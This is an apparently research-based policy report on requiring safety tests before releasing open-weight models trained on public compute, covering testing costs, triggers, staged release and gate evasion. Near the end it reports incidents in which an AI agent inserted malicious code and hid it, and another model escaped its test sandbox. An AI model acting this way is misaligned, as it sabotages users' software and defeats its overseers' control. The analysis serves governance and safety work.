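| Share of the whole allocation | 2.5% | 15% |
| Share of the hours left after training | 6% | 35% |
| Value at $2.50 an hour | $6,100 | $37,000 |
| Student's working time | About 1 week | About 6 weeks |
| Wait as a share of the doctorate | 2% | 12.5% |
| Wait as a share of the final year | 8% | 50% |

The one-month test is a nuisance, but the team could plan for it. The six-month test uses more than a third of the team's remaining research hours. The student may also finish the doctorate before anyone outside the university has used the model. The student can still write the thesis, but would have to drop any chapter about how other people use the model.

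Failing the test could be a much greater burden on the team than taking it. Retraining the model from scratch would take another 58,000 hours, and the team has at most 42,000, so it would have to apply for more time or give up releasing the weights.

The table is also based on testing only the finished model. Some teams publish intermediate versions, called checkpoints, so that scientists can study how a model learns. Pythia, a family of small open models, has 154 checkpoints for each model. Running a 500-hour question set on all 154 would take 77,000 hours, more than it took to train the example model.

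### Who gets the bill?

If developers pay, small ones pay proportionally more. A $300,000 audit adds 0.3% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train. But the example team's allocation is worth only $250,000 at $2.50 an hour, so the audit would more than double the cost of the project. The team may also have no cash to pay for it, since a computing award provides machine time. Tilde won €250,000 along with its computing time in the EU's 2024 competition, but an audit at the lowest estimated price would have cost more than that.

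Developers who choose and pay their own testers also give those testers a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this has caused recurring problems in other industries, even where payment did not depend on the result, because auditors want to be hired again. It recommends finding ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they examine.

If the programme covers the testing, its other users get less compute. Ten of the one-month tests above would take 24,500 H100 hours, which the programme could otherwise have given to people working on crop pests or cancer treatment. Money is a smaller problem for a large programme. NSF's award for running NAIRR is about $7 million a year, so two audits at $300,000 each would take about 9% of it. In August 2026, NSF also announced a separate $100 million programme to expand access to computing through regional hubs.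 A programme that tests several models can reuse its software and contracts, unlike a team testing only one, but it may also want its best-known model to pass.

If an independent testing body covers the cost, the money comes from taxpayers, donors or industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large laboratory study that the Forum, an industry body, funded with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit working on pandemic prevention. AI companies have also given METR free access to their models and free tokens for its evaluations. Having the testing body pay is cheapest for a university, but a body with a fixed budget has to decide what to test first. A government institute could reasonably test a powerful new company model before a small academic one. The university would then have to wait, unless the gate had a time limit.

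Under all three rules, the team still has to prepare the model and help the testers use it. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer tests take more of the developer's staff time, and suggest appointing one person to deal with the testers. At a university, that person is quite likely to be the doctoral student.

### The people waiting for the weights

Suppose 20 research groups plan to build on the university model. With a one-month delay, they would lose up to 20 group-months of work in total. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because most groups can do something else for a month. A group loses more if its funding ends soon or if it needs this particular model for an experiment, such as a study of how the model's training data affected its answers.

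Small companies are more likely to care about price. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told American lawmakers in December 2026 that companies across many industries benefit from open-weight models, partly through lower AI costs. The open letter of July 2026 made a similar argument. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories said that open weights let organisations use small, specialised models for most work and reserve expensive frontier models for the hardest problems. The signatories included Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which support open-source software, and Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups.

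These arguments are about keeping open models available, not about the cost of a month's delay. If a start-up spends $5,000 a month on a hosted model while it waits for an open one that it could run for $2,000, a month's delay costs it $3,000. A thousand such companies would lose $3 million, far more than the computing cost of the test, but few university models have that many companies waiting for them.

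Public bodies usually take longer than a month to buy and install software, so a short test would rarely affect them. A six-month test might, if it forced a ministry to delay adopting EUROPA until the next budget year.

Speakers of small languages have the fewest alternatives, so they may lose the most from each month of delay. The cost of testing could also hurt them. The Apertus team reviewed its models by hand in five languages, and EUROPA is supposed to cover 24. If one reviewer spent two weeks on each language, all 24 would take 48 weeks. A developer with little money could drop the smallest languages from the model, or it could test only the large ones, but then speakers of the others would not know whether the model's safeguards worked in their language.

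### Does delay push people to foreign models?

Companies that oppose restrictions on open models often say that restrictions would help China. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) describes the July letter as urging policymakers not to drive more users to Chinese systems. The same argument against a testing gate would be that people who cannot get a European or American model will download an untested Chinese one.

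People are willing to use Chinese models, which held most of the top places on OpenRouter in August 2026. But no testing gate had delayed Western open models, so those customers must have had other reasons, probably price and quality. Hugging Face is a clearer example of switching. It used a Chinese model to investigate that summer's break-in because of the safeguards in finished American models, so its choice is weak evidence of how people would react to a month's wait.

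There is no direct evidence that safety testing has made users switch to rival models. Researchers could look for it in two delays with known dates, OpenAI's postponement of gpt-oss in 2025 and Z.ai's two-week delay in August 2026. If downloads of rival models rose unusually fast during those delays and did not fall back afterwards, the argument that testing makes users switch would be much stronger.

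Some of the foreign models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, have also been safety-tested. A small public model released without testing could easily have had less scrutiny than either.

Most people waiting for a new public model are already using something else, so a month's delay may matter little. During a six-month delay, a company might build a product around a Chinese model and decide that switching to the public one isn't worth the trouble. Delay is therefore a more plausible argument against a long test than a short one.

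### How many models would a gate catch?

How much a testing gate would burden academics depends mostly on what triggers it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train. A separate Epoch AI list from mid-2025 named 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, all from companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also considered a relative trigger, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far.

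The table compares those counts with the publicly trained models discussed earlier. The H100 hours are based on 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The list of public models is far from complete.

| Trigger | H100 hours needed | Models worldwide | Publicly trained models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | At least 324 in May 2025 | BLOOM, Domyn Edge, Tilde's model, both Apertus 70B models |
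| 10^24 FLOP | 690,000 | No count | Both Apertus 70B models |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 33 in mid-2025 | None |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | About 30 projected by the start of 2027 | None |
| A tenth of the largest run | Rises over time | Typically 14 to 16 | None |

EUROPA will almost certainly exceed 10^24 FLOP when it comes out in 2027, and might exceed 10^25. A trigger of 10^24 FLOP would cover about one of these European models a year, counting EUROPA. South Korea's competition could add several more.

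An ordinary academic project is nowhere near that level. Even if the example team spent its entire allocation on a single training run, it would reach only about a seventh of 10^24. A computing centre could therefore exempt most new models based on the size of the award alone. Fine-tuned models need a separate rule, because a student who spends ten hours adapting Llama 3.1 405B starts with a model that is already above 10^25. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as its developer only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training compute.

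Most academics would not bear the burden of testing if the threshold were 10^24 FLOP or higher. The concern about burdening academics is stronger at 10^23 FLOP, because that threshold would cover several models built to serve particular languages.

It also applies to biologists if the trigger depends on the subject. Training the largest of the Isambard-AI protein models would take only about 4,000 H100 hours at the same speed, worth $10,000. Even the cheapest outside audit would cost 30 times as much. In some sciences, testing already routinely takes far more compute than training. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes The Well, a collection of physics simulations, where training one model takes 12 hours on an H100 and a full evaluation of its design takes 960. A gate for biology models would therefore apply to very few teams but could cost each of them a lot.

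### Could the burden grow?

A team that is exempt today may not stay exempt. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The median forecast is 165, about five times the number in mid-2025. Most of these models will probably come from companies, but a future Apertus update could be among them.

Regulators may also lower the compute threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* explains that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. A regulator who wanted to keep catching the same abilities would have to lower the threshold from time to time. The same paper calls a threshold of 10^24 the most cautious option but warns that it might burden developers unnecessarily.

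Thresholds could also rise. Epoch AI expects over 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, and says regulators will have to handle many models or raise their thresholds. A trigger set relative to the largest training run would rise automatically as those runs grew. The largest on Epoch AI's 2025 list was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A trigger at a tenth of that would be more than six times the compute used for Apertus 1.5. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the EU's threshold without a new law.

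Small teams may find this uncertainty harder to deal with than the test itself. The American review is voluntary, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the executive order expressly rules out a mandatory licensing system. Even so, Skadden, another law firm, advises developers of frontier models in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) to consider allowing up to 30 days for government access in their release plans. A university team with foreign partners may not be able to pay lawyers to help it follow a secret framework, as a large company can. Conner's list of unanswered questions includes whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

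Some teams would plausibly choose a smaller model or a different topic to avoid testing, though there is little evidence of how many have done so. The Apertus team tested its model without a legal duty to do so, but it had help from a national computing centre and three outside organisations. A doctoral student with a borrowed compute allocation would have much more reason to stay well below the testing threshold.

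## How can a testing gate be fitted into a programme committed to openness?

A programme can test models before release and still be open if it identifies before training starts which few models need testing, pays for the tests itself and lets most teams publish when the testers run late. Such a gate would work fairly well for large general models but badly for small biology models, because a team can train a small biology model without a public computer.

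Developers rarely do enough of this testing on their own. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four criteria for evaluating open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none. In 2024, the NTIA advised the US government to set criteria for which powerful models should be tested before their weights became widely available.

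### Choosing the trigger

A programme cannot test every model thoroughly. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning attacks take too much computing to run easily on thousands of models, so the programme needs a way to select the models that matter.

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply because a computing centre can measure it and a team can estimate it in its application. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute thresholds for these reasons, but says regulators should update them as algorithms improve.

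The weakness of a compute trigger is that a model's abilities increasingly depend on other things. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that spends longer on each answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can save compute by reusing existing models or by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that Z.ai held back for two weeks in August 2026, more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores for exploiting software flaws. Z.ai's model card attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement to later training on the same base model, so a trigger based only on the main training run would have treated the two versions as the same model.

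A programme could measure dangerous abilities directly instead. The voluntary American review does this for hacking, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The review covers closed models with state-of-the-art benchmark results, but people familiar with the plan said that companies and the White House could interpret that standard differently. A programme could avoid such confusion by publishing the score above which a model needs full testing. Every model would have to be tested to get a score, so the first test should be a short automatic screen. Testers should run it on a copy of the model with refusals removed, since a model that refuses every question scores zero. The screen can give a result only after training, and it cannot detect dangers that its questions don't cover.

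A trigger based on the field of research would catch small specialised models that the other two miss. For example, it could cover any model trained on the genomes of viruses that infect people. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argues that specialised data may be easier to control than models because it is often harder to obtain. But a general model can learn virology from ordinary web pages. A loosely worded rule could also catch a harmless model of crop viruses, so the programme would need to list the virus families the rule covers.

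The programme can combine these triggers by checking compute and field when a team applies, then running the short screen on the finished model.

### Screening at application

Reviewing a project before training lets the team filter the training data, which it cannot do afterwards without retraining. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, developers should also estimate the "safety gap" in advance, which is the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and a copy without them. This gap tends to widen as models get larger, so a team planning a very large model should expect the model's refusals to hide more dangerous ability.

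But reviewers see only a plan, written by people who want computing time, and even honest developers can be surprised, as Z.ai was by GLM-5.3's hacking ability. The framework therefore recommends retesting the affected parts of a model after a material change in its data, training methods, architecture, use of tools or form of release. Without that rule, a team could get approval for a weak chat model and use that approval to publish a capable hacking agent three months later.

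### Who tests, and for how long?

If the programme pays for the tests, the testers do not depend on the developer. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that government safety institutes commission tests from European firms, which would also help more testers get started. However, the programme has its own conflict of interest, because EuroHPC would be embarrassed to fail a model that had used up to 2.5% of its computing capacity for a year. An outside body should choose the testers, and the programme should publish the standard for failure before it knows which models will be tested.

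The testers also need good security. A mistake like the one that let Meta's Muse Spark reach the internet could release a model's weights during its safety test.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes choosing the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. To do that, researchers have to record how burdensome each test is as well as its results. A programme that tests several models a year could collect both.

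Testers need a deadline, but if the team may publish after 30 days whatever happens, it can gain by sending broken files and answering questions slowly. The 30 days should therefore start only when the testers have the model running. The testers should also be allowed one extension if they give the team written evidence of a possible danger.

Release by default is a poor rule for models that could, at worst, cause a pandemic when the testers are short of staff. A programme could instead require a decision before these models are released, but the testers would then have no reason to hurry, so someone else would have to take over the case if they missed a final deadline.

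### Results, appeals and failed models

Published results let outsiders check whether the gate treats teams fairly, and other developers can use the scores as a baseline for marginal risk. Too much detail would help attackers, especially if the testers had found a cheap way to retrain the model for harm. The programme could publish the scores, the testers' budget and the general type of attack, and keep the questions and training recipes private. It should set a date for publication, because disclosure can come after a model is already in use. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta disclosed the Muse Spark incident on 5 August 2026, although customers had been using the model since 9 July.

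Some safe models will fail the test by mistake, so teams need a way to appeal to people who did not run it. But a team could keep making small changes and resubmitting a model until it passes. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 60% of the time. If the team gets three attempts and the test's errors are independent, the chance that the model passes at least once rises from 40% to 78%. An appeals panel should therefore look at all the earlier results, and the team should have to explain what it changed.

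If a model fails the safety test, its team could still publish everything except the weights. For a large model, this would preserve much of the scientific value without giving many people a usable copy, because an outsider with the code and data would still need millions of chip-hours to train one. Withholding only the weights of a small model would give almost no protection, because retraining it takes little compute. The team would also have to withhold some of its code and data, as the developers of the Isambard-AI protein models did.

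### How staged release works

Staged release is an alternative to deciding once whether to publish or withhold a model. The developer gives more people access in steps and learns from each step before taking the next.

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in stages in 2019. In February it published only a version with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Researchers at partner universities studied the risks in the meantime. In a Cornell study, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

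Each stage of GPT-2's rollout was an irreversible release of a smaller model. The delay was also only effective while nobody else had built the full version. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding that version, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

Meta staged the release of its first LLaMA models differently in February 2023. It sent the weights, including those of a 65-billion-parameter model, to researchers it had approved case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the models kept spreading.

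When vetted researchers can download a model's weights, any one of them could leak the files. If each of 100 researchers independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Keeping the weights on a server avoids most of this risk, so hosted stages should come before any download.

Thinking Machines, the company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, set out a policy of this kind on 31 July 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes several forms of access:

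| Access | What people can do | What it is for | Can the company withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited hosted access | Selected defenders send the model requests | Finding and fixing weaknesses early | Yes |
| Monitored general access | Anyone can send requests | Seeing how people try to misuse the model | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Users retrain the model on the company's servers | Building defences and adapting the model | Yes |
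| Access to the model's internals | Vetted researchers examine and alter the model | Studying how safeguards fail | Yes, if the weights stay on the server |
| Public weights | Anyone can run and alter the model | Full independence from the company | No |

Hosted fine-tuning is the main addition to the older approaches. The company's Tinker service lets customers use their own data and training methods, while the company monitors them and can cut off their access. Hosted fine-tuning gives users many of the benefits of open weights, but it allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access.

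Under the policy, these stages do not automatically end in the release of the weights. The company has not yet specified what evidence would move a model to the next stage or what would stop it, but plans to publish criteria later. A private company can leave these criteria undecided, but a team with a mandate to release weights needs to know them before it starts.

The company justified publishing its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, on the grounds that their marginal risk was low. Four outside organisations tested Inkling for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and hacking, and loss of human control. The company also fine-tuned both models to stop refusing and found that they were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. OpenAI used a stronger attack on gpt-oss, also training the model to be better at biology and hacking.

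Z.ai went through its release stages in two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that at first only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws. Giving defenders a head start is useful even if the weights come out as planned, but two weeks is little time to fix that many flaws and get the repairs to users.

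Very long stages are less useful. Based on the average lag Epoch AI measured, even a public model that matched the closed frontier would probably have an open rival about four months later. A general hosted stage much longer than that would mostly delay the programme's own users, unless the model had an ability that the others lacked.

Someone also has to run the server, and the computing centre is better placed than a university department to do it. At two bytes per weight, a 400-billion-parameter model needs at least ten H100 chips. Running 16 of them for four months would take about 46,000 chip-hours, worth $115,000 at $2.50 an hour.

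### Does an early stage satisfy the open-science duty?

If a programme requires only findings to be open, a team meets its duty by publishing the paper, and the model can stay at an early stage of release for as long as necessary. Hosted access would probably not replace the paper under Horizon Europe's rules, but it would help other scientists check the paper's scores.

A team required to release its model's weights hasn't met that requirement until the weights are public, but it breaks the requirement only if it misses the deadline. The notices for EUROPA, the large European model due in 2027, do not set a deadline, so a few months of hosted access before release might be allowed under the award. A grant that required the weights by its final day would leave less time for this. Monitored general access might count as "widely available", the EU's wording for future projects of this kind,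 but access for 20 security companies would not.

People also disagree about whether a hosted model is open. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats openness as a spectrum. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source AI, has an article titled "There are no 'Degrees of Open'" (cited in Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A programme does not have to settle this. It can say that the model is not open yet, suspend the openness duty for a fixed number of months and state what the team must publish if the weights are never released. Without an end date, the early stage would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary closed product.

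### Three proposals

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants openness to increase with demonstrated safety. Z.ai and Concordia AI's November 2026 framework sorts models into three risk zones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes legal protection for companies in return for open releases.

| | Centre for Future Generations | November 2026 framework | Manhattan Institute |
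|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Open-weight models, with stricter demands on more capable ones | Open-weight models near the frontier in a dangerous ability | Capable models from companies that claim antitrust protection |
| Who tests | Safety institutes lead on thresholds and methods | Developers, with outside audits for the most capable models | Independent evaluators |
| What decides | Demonstrated safety, with no numerical thresholds | An overall judgement that puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone | Passing the evaluation |
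| If the model does badly | Vetted downloads, hosted experiments or no release | Staged or restricted access in the yellow zone, suspension in the red | No release until it passes |
| Duty to publish a safe model | No | No | Yes, on a schedule |

The tiers are the easiest of these to attach to public compute. In its EU submission, the Centre for Future Generations suggests giving open projects preference for time at Europe's AI factories, and a programme could make that preference conditional on a safety test. However, a team cannot plan around a tier without knowing where it starts. Existing tests can also reveal dangers but cannot prove that a model is safe, so a literal requirement to demonstrate safety could hold back every powerful model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes that outcome, although it accepts that frontier models may pose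 unfamiliar risks and that an open model may be impossible to withdraw.

The November framework is more useful for deciding how much testing to do. Models that exceed the closed frontier get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, those level with it get standard tests, and those well below it get a simplified check. Most publicly trained models would be in the last group. A model's zone depends on who might misuse it, where people will use it, what it can do and how well society could cope. A team would find such a broad judgement hard to appeal. A model could also be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences and unacceptable in one without them, but a public download is available in both. GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of staged release, but it is a less convincing one because its developer, Z.ai, helped to write the framework.

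Only the Manhattan Institute's proposal combines the test and a duty to release in one bargain. Leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate on security. Under the proposal, a company that took this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule once they had passed an independent risk evaluation. Requiring the largest companies to give something up in return for protection partly answers critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks, who, Axios reported, see scrutiny of open models as a way to entrench those companies.

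The companies may not get that protection, or may not need it. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law already allows such cooperation or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. The administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

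A public compute programme could offer the same bargain using computing time, which it already controls. In return, the team would have to submit its model for testing and release the weights if the model passed. But a company that would rather keep its model private benefits if the model fails, so it might exaggerate the danger or give the testers an unusually hazardous version. Testers would have to guard against that as well as against developers who hide a danger.

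### Three projects and one gate

Suppose a European programme adopts these rules:

1. Applicants declare their planned training compute, their data and any existing model they will start from.
2. The gate applies if the team plans to use more than 10^24 FLOP, or if it trains on genetic data from viruses that infect people. It also applies if a finished language model, with its refusals removed, beats every downloadable model on a short screen for hacking or biology.
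3. The programme pays an outside institute, which has 30 days to test the model. It can get one 30-day extension by giving the team written evidence of danger.
4. If the institute runs late, the team may publish. Virus models have to wait for a decision, and an appeals panel takes over after 90 days.
5. A model fails if an altered copy gives substantially more help with serious harm than models and tools that are already public. The team then publishes its paper and scores and offers hosted access where that is safe. It can appeal once.

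An American agency might have to limit itself to testing and reporting because of the legal problems with approval clauses. The three projects below and their test results are imaginary.

| | Small-language model | General model | Virus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 8 billion parameters | 400 billion, of which 40 billion are active | 1 billion parameters |
| Training tokens | 3 trillion | 15 trillion | 300 billion |
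| Training compute | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP |
| H100 hours | 100,000 | 2.5 million | 1,250 |
| Trigger | None | Compute | Field |
| Test | Short screen | Retraining for biology and hacking, and simulated attacks | Predictions about viruses, before and after fine-tuning |
| Time | A day or two | 60 days | 90 days |
| Outcome | Published | Published after defenders get early access | Weights withheld |

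The 8-billion-parameter model is for Icelandic, though most of its training text is in other languages. It uses about a seventh of the compute that would trigger the gate and scores far below the best open models on the screen. The team publishes it while the testers are still filing their results. An English screen could miss an ability to write convincing Icelandic scams, so a few of its questions should be in Icelandic.

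This team could avoid the gate by publishing the chat model and later training it into a hacking agent on another computer. The rules should therefore require a new screen for any later version the team publishes. The team could also start from a much stronger open-weight model and add Icelandic with very little compute. That would matter less, because anyone could already download the original, but the screen would show whether the extra training had made the Icelandic version more dangerous.

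The general model exceeds the compute trigger whether it is dense or a mixture of experts. If the trigger had been set at the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, only a dense version would have exceeded it.

In the first month, the institute finds that the model gives no added help in biology but is somewhat better than any open model at turning software flaws into attacks. The institute asks for the extension, and the programme gives security teams and software maintainers hosted access. By day 60, they have fixed the worst flaws the model found. The institute decides that the model's remaining lead is too small to count as substantial help, and the team publishes the weights. If the lead had been larger, the model would have stayed on the server until other open models matched it or the defences improved.

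A developer could get round this gate in several ways. It could declare a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP and finish the training on a private cloud, or use computing time from the country that hosts the machine. It could also publish an intermediate version before reaching the threshold. The programme can close these gaps by applying the gate to any weights derived from its computing time and by counting the total planned compute. A developer is less likely to split the training across machines at many sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that reaching 10^25 FLOP this way, over ordinary 100-megabit connections, would cost about three times as much as using one site.

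The virus model uses less than a five-hundredth of the compute that would trigger the testing gate, but the gate applies immediately because the model's training data includes viruses that infect people. Reviewers ask whether the project needs that data. If the team only wanted to study crop diseases, it could remove the data and the gate would no longer apply. This team needs the data because it wants to predict how influenza will change so that vaccine makers can prepare.

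The institute has no accepted benchmark that connects such predictions to a probability of harm, so it compares the model with public ones and finds that none comes close to matching it. After 90 days the appeals panel takes over and decides to withhold the weights. Approved virologists can use the model on a server, and the team publishes its methods in general terms. The team also has to withhold the training code and exact data list, because a stranger could use them to repeat the run for about $3,100.

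The low cost also makes this gate the easiest to avoid. With eight rented H100 chips, the team could train the model in six and a half days without applying to the programme. The team could also use the programme's computing time to train a model on bacteria and plant viruses, publish it as harmless and let somebody else add the missing genomes. Controls on specialised data would not help much, since public databases already contain the genomes of many human viruses.

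## Is irreversible release the strongest reason to attach testing to public compute?

Irreversible release is the best reason for testing a model before its weights are released. It is a weaker reason for attaching the test to public compute, because weights trained on a private machine are just as hard to take back. The state's role in producing the model is a better reason to single out public compute, especially if the state has required the release.

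The idea of attaching conditions to public compute began with concern about unpredictable abilities rather than irreversible release. In evidence to a British government review of computing, GovAI recommended extra review for users who received larger amounts of public compute. The government review did not adopt this recommendation, and Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023) repeated it in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. They were concerned that very large models develop abilities that are hard to predict, and their letter does not mention published weights. They mainly wanted to oversee models built by leading companies, few of which need public compute.

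### The argument and its premises

The argument from irreversibility has five premises:

1. Nobody can take back published weights.
2. The state supplied something the developer needed, so it shares responsibility for the model and can set conditions.
3. A test can detect enough danger to be worth doing.
4. The test costs little compared with the harm it could prevent.
5. A computing award is a suitable place for the rule.

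If all five premises hold, a programme should require a test before release. But the premises about irreversibility, detection and cost apply to any open-weight model, whoever paid for the compute, so only the other two give a reason to treat public compute differently.

The main objection to relying on irreversibility is that it matters only if the model might be dangerous. It doesn't matter that nobody can recall a model that identifies crop pests, because nobody needs to. In the invented example for the decision rule, irreversibility made the expected harm five times as large, but it would add nothing if the expected harm were otherwise zero.

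Irreversibility is still a good reason to treat publication differently from hosting. DeepSeek, one of the best-known publishers of open weights, assesses the two separately under a policy it released on 3 December 2026, because it has less control once the weights are out, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026). For every model it plans to publish, the company runs tests without the safeguards that operate on its servers.

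The premise about shared responsibility is more controversial. Officials choose who gets a computing award and know what it is for. This makes the award more like an export loan than a road, which a state can fund without becoming responsible for every driver who uses it to commit a crime. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) ask states to take additional steps with businesses that get substantial support from state agencies, such as export credit agencies. These include, where appropriate, requiring human rights due diligence, in which a business looks for harm its work might cause and acts on what it finds. The official commentary, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 4*, adds that the state's reason for stepping in gets stronger the more a business relies on taxpayers.

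The UN principles are not binding, and they were written with companies in mind, not university laboratories. They also provide more support for a duty to look for danger than for an official veto. Still, they show that the idea of extra responsibility for subsidised work is not new or unique to AI.

Existing tests can find dangers but can't show that a model is safe. A test that misses a danger usually leaves the public no worse off than having no test, unless people trust the model more because it passed. A ministry might skip its own security review, for instance, because EuroHPC had approved the model. A programme can reduce this risk by reporting what the testers tried and found, without certifying the model as safe. The premise that tests can detect dangers is weakest for virus models, which still lack an accepted benchmark.

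The objection about cost is probably right that most publicly trained models add too little risk to justify even a cheap test, but their funders hope the next ones will be more capable. EuroHPC JU (2026) described the winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge as a model designed to outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks. The European Commission expects EUROPA, the winning project, to perform at the forefront of global AI. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) calls for public policy to ensure that there is always at least one fully open model near the frontier. A funder can't easily promise a model as good as the best in the world and also argue that it will be too weak to need testing. If the model turns out to be weaker than promised, a short, inexpensive screen can show that.

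### Requiring release and permitting it

A state that requires a team to publish its weights is more responsible for the release than one that only allows it. Programmes differ in how much choice they leave the team:

| What the state does | Example | Who can still hold the weights back? |
|---|---|---|
| Permits release | NAIRR pilot | The team |
| Accepts published findings instead | EU Large AI Grand Challenge (2024) | The team |
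| Chooses teams that have offered to be open | South Korea's national model competition | Unclear |
| Requires release | EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge (2026) | The team, only if the funder agrees or the award has an exception |

South Korea is an in-between case. The five consortia that its science ministry chose in August 2025 had themselves proposed open-source policies that would let other companies use their models commercially, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The ministry welcomed these policies. A team that later withheld its weights might not break a rule, but it would have reason to worry about the next round of the competition.

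The difference between permitting release and mandating it matters most when a team discovers a danger late. If the programme only permits release, the team can change its mind. Under a mandate, the state decided on release before anyone could know what the model would be able to do.

Suppose tests find serious dangers in ten models, and one team in ten would publish anyway. If the programme permits release without requiring it, nine teams hold back voluntarily, so a power to block publication stops one release. If the programme requires release, all ten teams have to publish, and the same power stops ten. But the funder could get most of that benefit by exempting dangerous models from this requirement, because nine of the ten teams would use the exemption. The funder would still need to require testing, since a team can't claim the exemption for a danger it hasn't looked for.

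This is the best argument for attaching a test to public compute. A funder that requires release should at least pay for a test and excuse the team from publishing if the result is bad. In the United States, this arrangement would also avoid most of the legal problems of giving an agency a veto, because the team would make the final decision.

One objection is that a mandate may change nothing. Domyn, which leads the EUROPA consortium, has promised to make its model fully open and might have done so without a mandate. But it made that promise before the model existed, and it might change its mind after seeing what the finished model can do.

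Another objection is that a cyberattack using a model does the same harm whether a funder required the model's release or only allowed it. That is right, so a programme that only allows release still has a reason to act when it knows about a serious danger. The mandate affects how much of the responsibility belongs to the funder, and how easily the funder can reduce the risk by changing its own rules.

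### Other reasons for a test

Several other arguments lead to some kind of safety testing, but they support different rules:

| Reason | What it best supports | Is it specific to public compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall published weights | A test just before release, for all open-weight developers | No |
| The state requires release | A test before release, with an exception to the mandate | Yes |
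| Closed models are usually more capable and have caused serious incidents | Testing and containment during development, under a law for all developers | No |
| The public should get information in return for its subsidy | A published test report, even if the model stays closed | Yes |
| Some small biology models may be dangerous | Review before training, and a law that also covers private machines | Partly |

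The most serious recent incidents involved closed models, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the accident with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. MacCarthy adds a case from UK AISI, which reported that an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then tried to hide what it had done. None of these incidents required anyone to download weights, so a test just before publication would have come too late or never taken place.

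According to MacCarthy, the open model Kimi K3 also escaped from the environment where researchers were testing it, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. He wants Congress to require safety reviews for both open and closed models.

These incidents do suggest one condition for public programmes, which is to control what a model can reach during development. A team that trains a hacking agent on a shared supercomputer puts other users at risk well before it publishes anything. The computing centre could require the team to test the agent on an isolated network, which would be sensible even if the team never intended to release the weights.

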